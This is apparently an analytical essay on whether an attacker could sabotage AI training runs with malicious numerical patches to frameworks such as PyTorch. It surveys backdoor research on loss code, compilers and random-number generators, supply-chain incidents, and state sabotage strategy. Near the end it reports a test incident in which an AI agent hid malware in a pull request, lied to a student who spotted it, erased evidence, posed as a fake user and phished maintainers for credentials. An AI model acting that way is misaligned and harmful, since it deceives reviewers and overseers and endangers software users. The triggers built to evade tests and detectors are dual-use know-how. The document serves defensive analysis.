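The main clue to the origin of fast16 is a 2017 leak of tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA) by a group called the Shadow Brokers. The leak included a list of drivers that NSA operators might find on a target's computer, with advice on avoiding clashes with other hacking operations. For fast16, the advice was that there was nothing to see and they should carry on. So the NSA knew about the driver and apparently didn't consider it a threat. That would make sense if the driver belonged to the US or an ally, but it doesn't prove that the NSA wrote it.

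SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports that the United States may have developed the malware. Schneier on Security's *Fast16 Malware* (2026) goes further, calling it probably American and stating that it was used against Iran. The link to Iran is circumstantial. SentinelLABS cites public reporting that connects LS-DYNA with Iranian research relevant to nuclear weapons, but neither SentinelLABS nor Symantec identifies an infected site.

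The evidence of actual damage is weaker still. Reversemode supposes, without direct evidence, that the sabotage worked, and Symantec writes that the users' reaction remains unclear. One clue is that the rules for an older version of the simulation software seem to come after those for a newer one. If the attackers added rules in order, the users may have noticed strange results and gone back to the older version, which the attackers then targeted as well. In that case, the users suspected their software but didn't find the cause.

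The fast16 case shows that a well-resourced attacker thought numerical sabotage was worth years of work, since its rules cover up to ten versions of the target programs. It offers little evidence about code review, because fast16 changed programs after their owners had installed them. LS-DYNA's developers could have reviewed every line of their source code and found nothing wrong.

### A second task hidden in the loss code

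The academic attack most similar to a malicious patch changes the code that calculates a model's loss. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) assumes an attacker who knows roughly what the model is for but can't see the training data, the training run or the finished model. During training, the altered code creates examples that contain a trigger, labels them with the attacker's chosen answer, and trains the model on them alongside its real task. Inspecting the original training data would not reveal the attack, because the code leaves that data unchanged.

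The resulting models behaved almost normally until they met the trigger:

| Task | Trigger | Accuracy on the real task, clean and altered code | Accuracy on the attacker's task, clean and altered code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising objects, trained from scratch | A nine-pixel pattern | 65.3%, 65.3% | 0%, 99% |
| Recognising objects, fine-tuned | One pixel | 69.1%, 68.9% | 0%, 99% |
| Counting faces | One pixel | 87.3%, 86.9% | 4%, 62% |
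| Judging whether film reviews are positive | The name "Ed Wood" | 91.4%, 91.3% | 53%, 98% |

In the face-counting example, the trigger made the model identify particular people. In the last example, an innocent reviewer could set off the behaviour just by mentioning the director.

The models were small, with 18 layers in the object-recognition model and 82 million parameters in the language model that judged reviews. The attack also needs a good deal of new code to produce the extra examples, calculate a second loss and balance it against the first. A reviewer who read the patch would have a fair chance of asking what that code was for.

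Automated tests might not catch malicious code in the loss computation. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests in three popular libraries built on PyTorch checked the shape of the loss but not its value. Comparing the loss with a hand-calculated value would be a better test, but it would work only if the malicious code ran during the test.

The proposed defence uses the computational graph, the record of operations that the framework keeps for the backward pass. An expert approves and signs the correct graph, and the training program compares its own graph with that one at every step. The second loss needs extra operations, so it would change the graph. The defence wouldn't help much against a GPU kernel that multiplied its output by 1.005, because the graph would still list the same operator in the same place.

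### Attacks through the compiler

A compiler can also change how a correctly trained model behaves. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered TVM, a compiler that prepares trained models for use. The altered compiler adds code that checks the input for a hidden pattern and replaces the model's answer if the pattern is present. In one demonstration, the pattern was a specific spacing between occurrences of the word "and". That spacing did not occur anywhere in a copy of Wikipedia, so ordinary test data would be very unlikely to contain it.

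In tests on image models and on BERT, an early language model, the attack succeeded every time the trigger was present and did not reduce accuracy on normal inputs. The compiler does not change the model's parameters, so inspecting them does not reveal the attack.

Clifford and colleagues assume that the attacker controls all or part of the compiler. An attacker could get that control by offering an existing project a new optimisation or support for a new chip, with the backdoor hidden inside. They did not test whether a project's reviewers would accept such a patch. They expect that only a line-by-line reading would expose the backdoor, since the code has no memory errors for a scanner to find.

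One defence they discuss is to run the compiled model twice, once with a little random noise added to the input. The noise should disrupt the trigger, so two completely different answers would be suspicious. This doubles the computation, and a more robust trigger could still work despite the noise. They conclude that users need a verifiable record of how each compiled program was produced from its source. An equivalence checker should in principle detect the extra check, because the compiled program no longer computes the same function as the original, but current tools have trouble with programs as large as a whole model.

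*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the compiler is an official, unmodified version and the attacker supplies the model. In three ordinary models, rounding differences from compilation altered the outputs by less than a millionth and never changed the model's decision on 100 random test inputs.

In one attack, researchers trained models so that the tiny numerical change introduced by compilation would push a value past a threshold when a trigger was present, and later layers would amplify the effect. Before compilation, the trigger did nothing and four backdoor detectors found no problem. After compilation, the trigger worked every time. The main tests covered six models, three compilers (including PyTorch's) and two types of hardware. Testing the compiled model as well as the original is an obvious precaution, but some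 detectors need the backward pass, which compiled models often can't run.

Rounding can change a model's prediction even without an attacker. Chen and colleagues searched 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and, for 31 of them, found inputs on which compiling the model changed its prediction. On these inputs, the model's two highest scores were nearly equal. If the scores are 0.4000002 and 0.4000001, a change of a millionth can reverse their order.

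The attacker here built the model around a rounding difference that already existed. The author of a patch to training code would have to plant a trigger through rounding in a model that somebody else will design and train, and none of this shows that a patch could do that.

### Altered random numbers

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, attacked a method for certifying that small changes to an image won't change a model's answer. The method, called randomised smoothing, adds random noise to the image thousands of times and counts how often each answer comes up. Leaving out a correction for sampling error, and counting all other answers together, the certified distance is

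R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the share of the most common answer, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. With σ = 0.25, a share of 90% gives a distance of 0.32 and a share of 99% gives 0.58. If altered noise makes the model look more consistent than it is, the certificate promises too much.

The attacker in this study can change only the random-number generator. The researchers altered NumPy's default generator and tested a 110-layer image model on 500 small images. In the most extreme setting, the certified distance was 81 times too large for the worst-affected image, and it more than doubled for 18% of the images that both versions classified the same way. Under milder settings, it more than doubled for 5% to 13% of them.

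A standard set of 15 randomness tests from NIST, the US standards agency, did not detect the altered generator. The tests look for patterns in the raw bits because they are meant to check generators used in cryptography. Dahiya and colleagues want NIST to update its guidelines to suit machine learning.

It would also help to test the numbers as the program uses them. In the setting with the 81-fold error, all the noise was positive, although half of it should have been negative. The average of 10,000 such values would be about 0.8 standard deviations instead of nearly zero. That is 80 standard errors too high, so a test that takes a fraction of a second would catch this version.

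The attack falsified a safety certificate and did not alter training. Dahiya and colleagues and Clifford and colleagues both mention an earlier attack that planted a backdoor during training by changing the order in which the model saw its examples. According to Clifford and colleagues, the trigger in that attack worked 45% of the time on average, with a range of 16% to 91%. The order presumably has to suit the particular data, so a merely biased random number generator would be unlikely to have the same effect.

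Dahiya and colleagues recount how the NSA pushed NIST to include a sabotaged random number generator, Dual EC DRBG, in a standard in the early 2000s. Researchers had raised doubts about it by 2005, but NIST kept it, and the security company RSA made it the default in one of its products. Documents leaked in 2013 confirmed that the NSA had a programme to weaken encryption standards. The sabotage was meant to make supposedly secret numbers predictable, rather than to make a calculation wrong. The case is worrying for code review because the generator went into use even though outside experts had noticed the problem early.

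### General degradation, failed runs and triggered behaviour

None of these reports and papers describes a malicious numerical patch to a major training framework. Clifford and colleagues mention a malicious dependency that reached PyTorch users, but that was a separate package containing malicious code, and not a change to PyTorch's arithmetic. Evidence about what such a patch could achieve therefore has to come partly from honest bugs:

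| Outcome | Closest evidence | Model | Could a small numerical edit be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model is generally worse | An accidental rounding fault in FlashAttention-3 raised the final loss by 0.2 nats | 450 million parameters | Yes |
| The run fails | An accidental rounding fault in FlashAttention made the loss explode | A small GPT-2 | Yes, under some conditions |
| The model misbehaves on inputs the attacker chose | Altered loss code taught the model a second task | 82 million parameters | No demonstration so far |

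An attacker needs the least control to cause general degradation, which the DeepSpeed bug caused by accident. Making a run fail reliably is harder. The FlashAttention faults, for example, caused trouble only when the model's values developed in a certain way.

Triggered behaviour is much harder to produce because the attacker has to get both the trigger and the response to it into the model. In Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's attack, the new code contains both, while in the data-ordering attack they come from the choice of examples. A gradient that is 0.5% too large contains neither, so it is hard to see how it could make a model classify one particular picture as a hen.

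fast16 and ImpNet avoided this difficulty because their code was running when somebody used the program. They could watch for the right conditions and replace the answer on the spot. A patch to training code has no such opportunity once the model is finished, unless the same code also runs the model. Whatever the attacker wants has to be in the parameters by then.

The blind backdoor might well work on larger models, since recognising a name or a few pixels is an easy extra task. But the largest training runs spread the loss calculation over many GPUs, and their engineers watch speed and memory closely. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that their attack increased both training time and memory use. They argued that most users wouldn't notice because they don't know what to expect, but a team that has run the same code for weeks on thousands of GPUs usually does.

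## Whether an attacker would choose this route

A public patch is only one way to damage a training run, and it only works if many things go right. Criminals who want money have little reason to try it, because they can make money sooner with stolen passwords. A state that wants to slow a rival's AI project has more reason, especially if the rival runs open-source code on a network that is hard to break into.

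### Six premises and their product

Suppose an attacker wants to harm one laboratory's next large model by altering PyTorch. The plan works only if all of these premises hold:

1. PyTorch's reviewers merge the patch.
2. The laboratory installs a version that contains it.
3. The altered code runs with the laboratory's hardware, number formats and settings.
4. The effect survives later changes, such as a rewrite of the same GPU kernel.
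5. The effect is large enough to matter to the attacker.
6. Nobody notices until the harm is done.

The table gives each premise a probability, assuming the premises above it hold. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for this kind of attack. The second column is for an employee who puts the patch into the laboratory's own copy of the framework.

| Premise | Outside contributor | Laboratory insider |
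|---|---|---|
| Merged | 40% | 70% |
| Installed | 70% | 100% |
| Runs in the target's configuration | 50% | 95% |
| Survives later changes | 60% | 80% |
| Large enough to matter | 30% | 40% |
| Stays unnoticed | 50% | 50% |
| All six | 1.3% | 11% |

Each step looks fairly achievable for the outsider, but the whole plan works only about one time in 80. The DeepSpeed bug shows that all the steps can succeed together, since it met the equivalent of all six conditions. But it was an accident with no particular target, so it only required that somebody was running the affected code.

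Multiplying separate estimates for each premise gives the wrong answer because some of the premises are linked. A stronger fault does more harm but is easier to notice. Suppose the attacker is equally likely to end up with a weak fault or a strong one. The weak fault has a 10% chance of doing enough harm and a 90% chance of staying hidden, and the strong one has the reverse. Both chances average 50%, which multiply to 25%, but either fault has only a 9% chance of both doing enough harm and staying hidden.

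Knowledge of the target has the opposite effect. Suppose the attacker has a 50% chance of learning how the laboratory trains its models. Premises 2 to 4 might each have a 90% chance of holding with that knowledge and a 30% chance without it. Each premise then has a 60% chance overall. Multiplying those three chances gives 22%, but the chance that all three hold is 38%.

An attacker can also try more than once. Ten independent attempts, each with a 1.3% chance of success, would have about a 12% chance of succeeding at least once. Attempts from one account would not be independent, though, because developers who caught one patch would probably recheck the others, as Linux developers did with patches from the University of Minnesota.

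### What recent attackers took

The case for doubting that an attacker would choose this route starts with what attackers have done after getting into AI software. On 24 March 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which Python users download packages. LiteLLM is a library that connects programs to different companies' language models. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026), the malicious versions contained a program that steals credentials (passwords, keys and other secrets that give access to accounts) and another that installs further malware.

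ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reports that the malicious code was not in LiteLLM's public source, so TeamPCP didn't need to get it past a reviewer. The group had first compromised Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system installed automatically. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) reports that the malicious versions were available for only 40 minutes. The figure in the title is the security company CloudSEK's estimate of how many organisations were exposed, and CloudSEK cautions that it needs independent verification.

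A similar attack in April reached Lightning, a library used for AI training. Semgrep's *Shai-Hulud Themed Malware Found in the PyTorch Lightning AI Training Library* (2026) describes two malicious versions that stole credentials as soon as a program loaded them. Costa, in *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise*, concludes that the attackers bypassed the project's normal build system, since neither version had a matching release on GitHub. According to GCVE's public record *MAL-2026-3201* (2026), the malware also tried to use stolen credentials to spread to other packages. The attackers could run any code inside other people's training programs, so they could have altered gradients, but they stole credentials instead.

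LiteLLM suffered a second attack in October 2026. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, traces it to a file the company published by mistake in May. The file contained the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents (AI models that carry out tasks with little supervision). The company removed the file but did not cancel the key. An attacker used it to take control of all LiteLLM's code repositories and then released a version that stole credentials. Users downloaded it about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they gave access to.

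A change that PyTorch merged just before its August 2026 deadline would have reached most users in September, and any damage to a large model might take months more. If a theft has a 50% chance of working and a malicious patch has a 1.3% chance, a successful patch has to be worth about 40 times as much as a successful theft to be the better bet, even ignoring the delay. An extortionist would also struggle to find someone willing to pay for making a rival's model slightly worse. Stolen credentials have obvious uses, and after the March attack an FBI official quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* expected further break-ins and extortion.

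These incidents are good evidence of what criminals want, but much weaker evidence about a patient saboteur. Thieves expose themselves when they use what they have stolen, whereas a successful numerical patch might leave nothing to report. For example, no public analysis of fast16 appeared for about 20 years.

### Easier ways to sabotage a run

Even an attacker who wants sabotage has better options than a public patch if they can get into the target's network. They can read the laboratory's settings, alter the installed framework on those machines alone, and watch whether the change works. The attack then no longer depends on the first two premises, and the third becomes easy to check. fast16 is an example of this approach.

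An intruder may also gain more from stealing a model than from sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think China could very likely steal a US company's model if it wanted to. A commenter on their essay argues that theft is a kind of sabotage because it shrinks the victim's lead. Theft also gives the attacker a model, while a successful malicious patch only weakens a rival.

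A malicious patch to PyTorch would also reach people the attacker has no reason to harm. University researchers, companies and hospitals would install the same release, and laboratories in the attacker's own country might too. A state could give its own laboratories a corrected version, but then many engineers would have a copy that differed from the public one in a few suspicious lines, and any of them might ask why.

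Finally, the attempt leaves a permanent record, whereas an intruder can at least try to delete the evidence. Git, which stores the code's history, keeps the patch, its date and the account that submitted it, and thousands of people have copies of that history. GitHub normally keeps the discussion as well. Checking tools are improving quickly, so a fault that nobody can find this year may be easy to find in three years, and investigators could then examine everything else the account had contributed.

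### Delay, distrust and deniability

A state may choose this attack because it cares more about delaying a rival than about stealing its data. Under the assumptions used earlier, offsetting a 1% increase in reducible loss takes 22% more compute. On the same machines, a 100-day run would need another 22 days to reach the intended result. Wildeford and Delaney judged that China was only about six months behind the United States when they wrote, so three weeks would be about an eighth of the gap. That delay would be useful but hardly decisive, and the victim could shorten it by adding GPUs.

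One change can reach many laboratories. In the illustrative table, once PyTorch has merged the patch, it has about a 3% chance of harming any particular laboratory. With 20 laboratories and independent outcomes, the chance of harming at least one would be 47%. The patch has a 40% chance of being merged, so the overall chance is about 19%, compared with 1.3% for a single target. The true figure would be lower, because a laboratory that found the fault would probably warn the others. But an attacker willing to slow any of several companies still has much better odds than one with a single target.

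An attack can still set a laboratory back after the fault is discovered. If the laboratory finds the fault 30 days into a run and restarts, it loses a month. It may also distrust the rest of its software. Linux developers rechecked hundreds of the University of Minnesota's patches, although none of the deliberately flawed ones had got in. If a laboratory had to recheck years of changes to its gradient and random-number code before the next run, that could delay it longer than the fault did.

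A numerical fault is also much easier than a password stealer to pass off as an accident. If the author apologised and fixed it promptly, most reviewers would accept the apology, and they would usually be right to. Even if investigators suspected a state, they would find it difficult to prove its involvement to other governments.

### Sabotage as state strategy

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make the best-known argument that states will sabotage each other's AI projects in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They expect major powers to sabotage any rival's attempt to build superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work) before it succeeds, because the winner might dominate everyone else. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

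Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of measures that runs from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres. Near the bottom, insiders or hackers quietly spoil a training run, and the randomness of training helps hide the cause. The researchers compare this sabotage with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. A malicious numerical patch would be sabotage of this kind.

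David Abecassis doubts that such sabotage would achieve much. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he argues that developers track a model's performance so closely that they would plausibly notice interference long before training ended. They could then return to an earlier saved copy, so the attack would delay them but not stop them. He adds that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In tabletop exercises he has seen, the US and China often sabotaged each other covertly, and both continued more slowly.

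The argument about tracking is weaker for small numerical faults than for obvious ones. BLOOM's clipping bug, for example, did not show in the loss curve. Restoring a checkpoint helps only if the fault arrived partway through the run. If the altered code was in the framework from the start, every checkpoint contains its effects. The team could correct the code, continue from the latest checkpoint and perhaps undo much of the damage, but it would first have to find the fault. Abecassis's broader point, that sabotage delays a project without stopping it, seems right for this kind of patch.

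Wildeford and Delaney warn that sabotage is also dangerous for the saboteur, since the US government declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A patch that slowed one company's training would be unlikely to provoke that response, but a state that corrupted software all over the world could not be sure how governments would react. Wildeford and Delaney also think that sabotage makes a poor threat because neither side can count on it working.

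In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that the threat of sabotage can be useful even if sabotage isn't certain to succeed. A state that expects sabotage has to spend money on protecting its projects instead of on research. They also argue that deterrence doesn't depend on knowing who carried out an attack, because the prospect of sabotage can discourage a project either way.

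That may be true of sabotage in general, but a secret patch is a poor deterrent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that MAIM works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it. A patch can't deter anyone who doesn't know about it, and if a state revealed the patch to make a point, PyTorch would remove the code within days. States might still use one for covert delay, which doesn't require the victim to know.

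A saboteur would have trouble finding out whether a malicious patch had worked. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that rivals cannot reliably see each other's progress. If a laboratory releases a disappointing model, the saboteur can't easily tell whether the patch, the data or an ordinary mistake was responsible. A state that needed to know would want spies inside the laboratory, and those spies could probably do more damage directly.

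A laboratory's security affects which method a state would choose to attack it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) observes that mutual sabotage requires an awkward level of security, strong enough to keep out criminals but weak enough to let in states. It does not specify which methods states would use. Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most laboratories remarkably lax, which supports their claim that sabotage is feasible but also means that a state has less need to attack through a public patch. As laboratories lock down their networks, code they download from outside becomes relatively more attractive to an attacker.

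### Outsiders, maintainers and insiders

The attacker's position changes both the odds and the alternatives:

| Attacker | Main advantage | Main obstacle | Likely alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside contributor | A new identity costs little | Needs somebody else's approval and knows little about the target | Stealing a maintainer's login |
| Trusted maintainer | Colleagues expect sound work and accept explanations | Years of preparation and a reputation to lose | Tampering with a release |
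| Laboratory insider | Knows the configuration and may avoid any public record | A short list of suspects if somebody finds the fault | Altering data or settings, or stealing the model |
| AI agent with commit access | Can write and test many changes quickly | Logs of its work, and any limits on what it may merge | Using its access to steal credentials |

The outsider is in the weakest position. Getting a patch merged may not be the hardest part, since reviewers in the experiments with planted faults often missed even simple faults. The outsider also has to guess which code the target runs and whether the effect will last.

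A maintainer has better odds of approval, though the project may require a second reviewer. This protection assumes that different people control the two accounts. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers in the October incident used stolen access tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them. The person behind the xz backdoor earned a maintainer's trusted position by appearing honest, but stealing a maintainer's access can be much quicker.

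The insider is the most worrying human attacker. An employee can find out which GPU kernels a training run uses and how large a change the team would dismiss as noise. The patch can go into a private repository, where it harms no bystanders and fewer people will read it. But the sceptic's objection applies here too, because an employee with that much access could spoil the training data or change the learning rate instead of writing a wrong derivative.

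An AI agent with commit access, meaning permission to merge code, creates two risks. Someone could take control of the agent and use its permissions, much as the October attacker got into LiteLLM's repositories through the tool that ran its agents. Or the agent itself could decide to submit malicious code while pursuing a task its operators set.

### An AI agent that pressed a maintainer

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real project. It had no commit access, so it had to persuade a human. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed the case on 4 August. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its researchers had given agents a hacking exercise on a simulated company network. They had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse.

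One agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, wrongly concluded that it could take over a machine in the exercise by infecting a public program called myNetwork. It spent 34 hours on the attempt, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The agent submitted a pull request that combined a working bug fix with hidden code for installing malware. The hidden code was designed to stay inactive during automated tests, so passing them would have been very weak evidence that the pull request was safe.

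Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, noticed the malware and posted a warning. He was not a reviewer for the project. He was looking for open-source work to improve his chances of an internship, according to NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*. The agent denied his claim and rewrote the pull request's history to remove the evidence. It then posed as an ordinary user of the program, using a second account, and said it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong.

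SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the pressure made Demir begin to doubt himself. He ran the code on an isolated system, asked Claude to help evaluate it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer then rejected the pull request. The agent had also sent the maintainer and another developer deceptive messages, some with malware attached, to try to get GitHub credentials and merge the code itself.

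Across 122 runs with seven models, AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 came from one agent's sustained effort. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

The conditions were unusual. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had to go outside the exercise to solve it, though agents also broke the limits in runs with correct instructions. AISI is not sure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The behaviour also appeared in a later test, described in *New AISI Report Details How GPT-6 Astra Turned CTF Challenges* (Gooding, 2026), in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fake accounts and deceptive pull requests against simulated open-source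 projects.

The myNetwork case is good evidence that an agent can keep up a campaign of deception against reviewers, but weaker evidence that an agent would choose a numerical patch, because this one wanted control of a machine and used ordinary malware. Demir could settle the argument by running the code. If the dispute had been about whether a gradient should contain a factor of 1.005, running the code would have produced a plausible number, and a second account that claimed to have checked the derivation would have been harder to refute. A reviewer in that position would need a reference implementation or a proof.

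PyTorch has some protection against this tactic, because approval from an ordinary user doesn't count towards a merge, however convincing the account looks. The larger worry is an agent that already has a maintainer's permissions, since it wouldn't have to persuade anybody.

### How laboratories install, modify and retest frameworks

Much of the disagreement is about what happens between a PyTorch release and a large training run. Laboratories can pin their software, which means staying on one version until somebody decides to change it. Suppose a fault stays in the newest release for three months before PyTorch removes it. A laboratory that updates once a year, on a date unrelated to the fault, has a 25% chance of installing it, and may then keep it for a year unless somebody warns its staff. A laboratory that updates every month will almost certainly install the fault, but will also get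 the fix within a month of its release.

Heavy modification of public code protects a laboratory against an outsider who knows only that code. A laboratory that replaces PyTorch's attention code with its own GPU kernel will never run an altered version of the original, so the third premise fails. But a private kernel also helps an insider, because it has fewer users who might notice a fault and fewer independent versions to compare it with.

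Retesting probably matters most. If a large laboratory ran a short comparison like Argonne's on its real configuration after each update, and traced every difference to a specific change, many malicious patches would at least attract attention. The attacker would then need an innocent explanation that satisfied someone who already had the evidence. If the laboratory checked only that the loss was still falling, the same patches could easily go unnoticed.

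The value of delay is harder to establish. If a few weeks could decide which country first automates AI research, a state might accept a small chance of success and a long wait. If competitors stay close and can copy or steal each other's advances, losing a few weeks matters much less. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient so that rivals have less to gain from disrupting it. For training software, that could mean keeping an independent implementation ready, so that engineers who suspect the framework can compare the two and keep working while they investigate.
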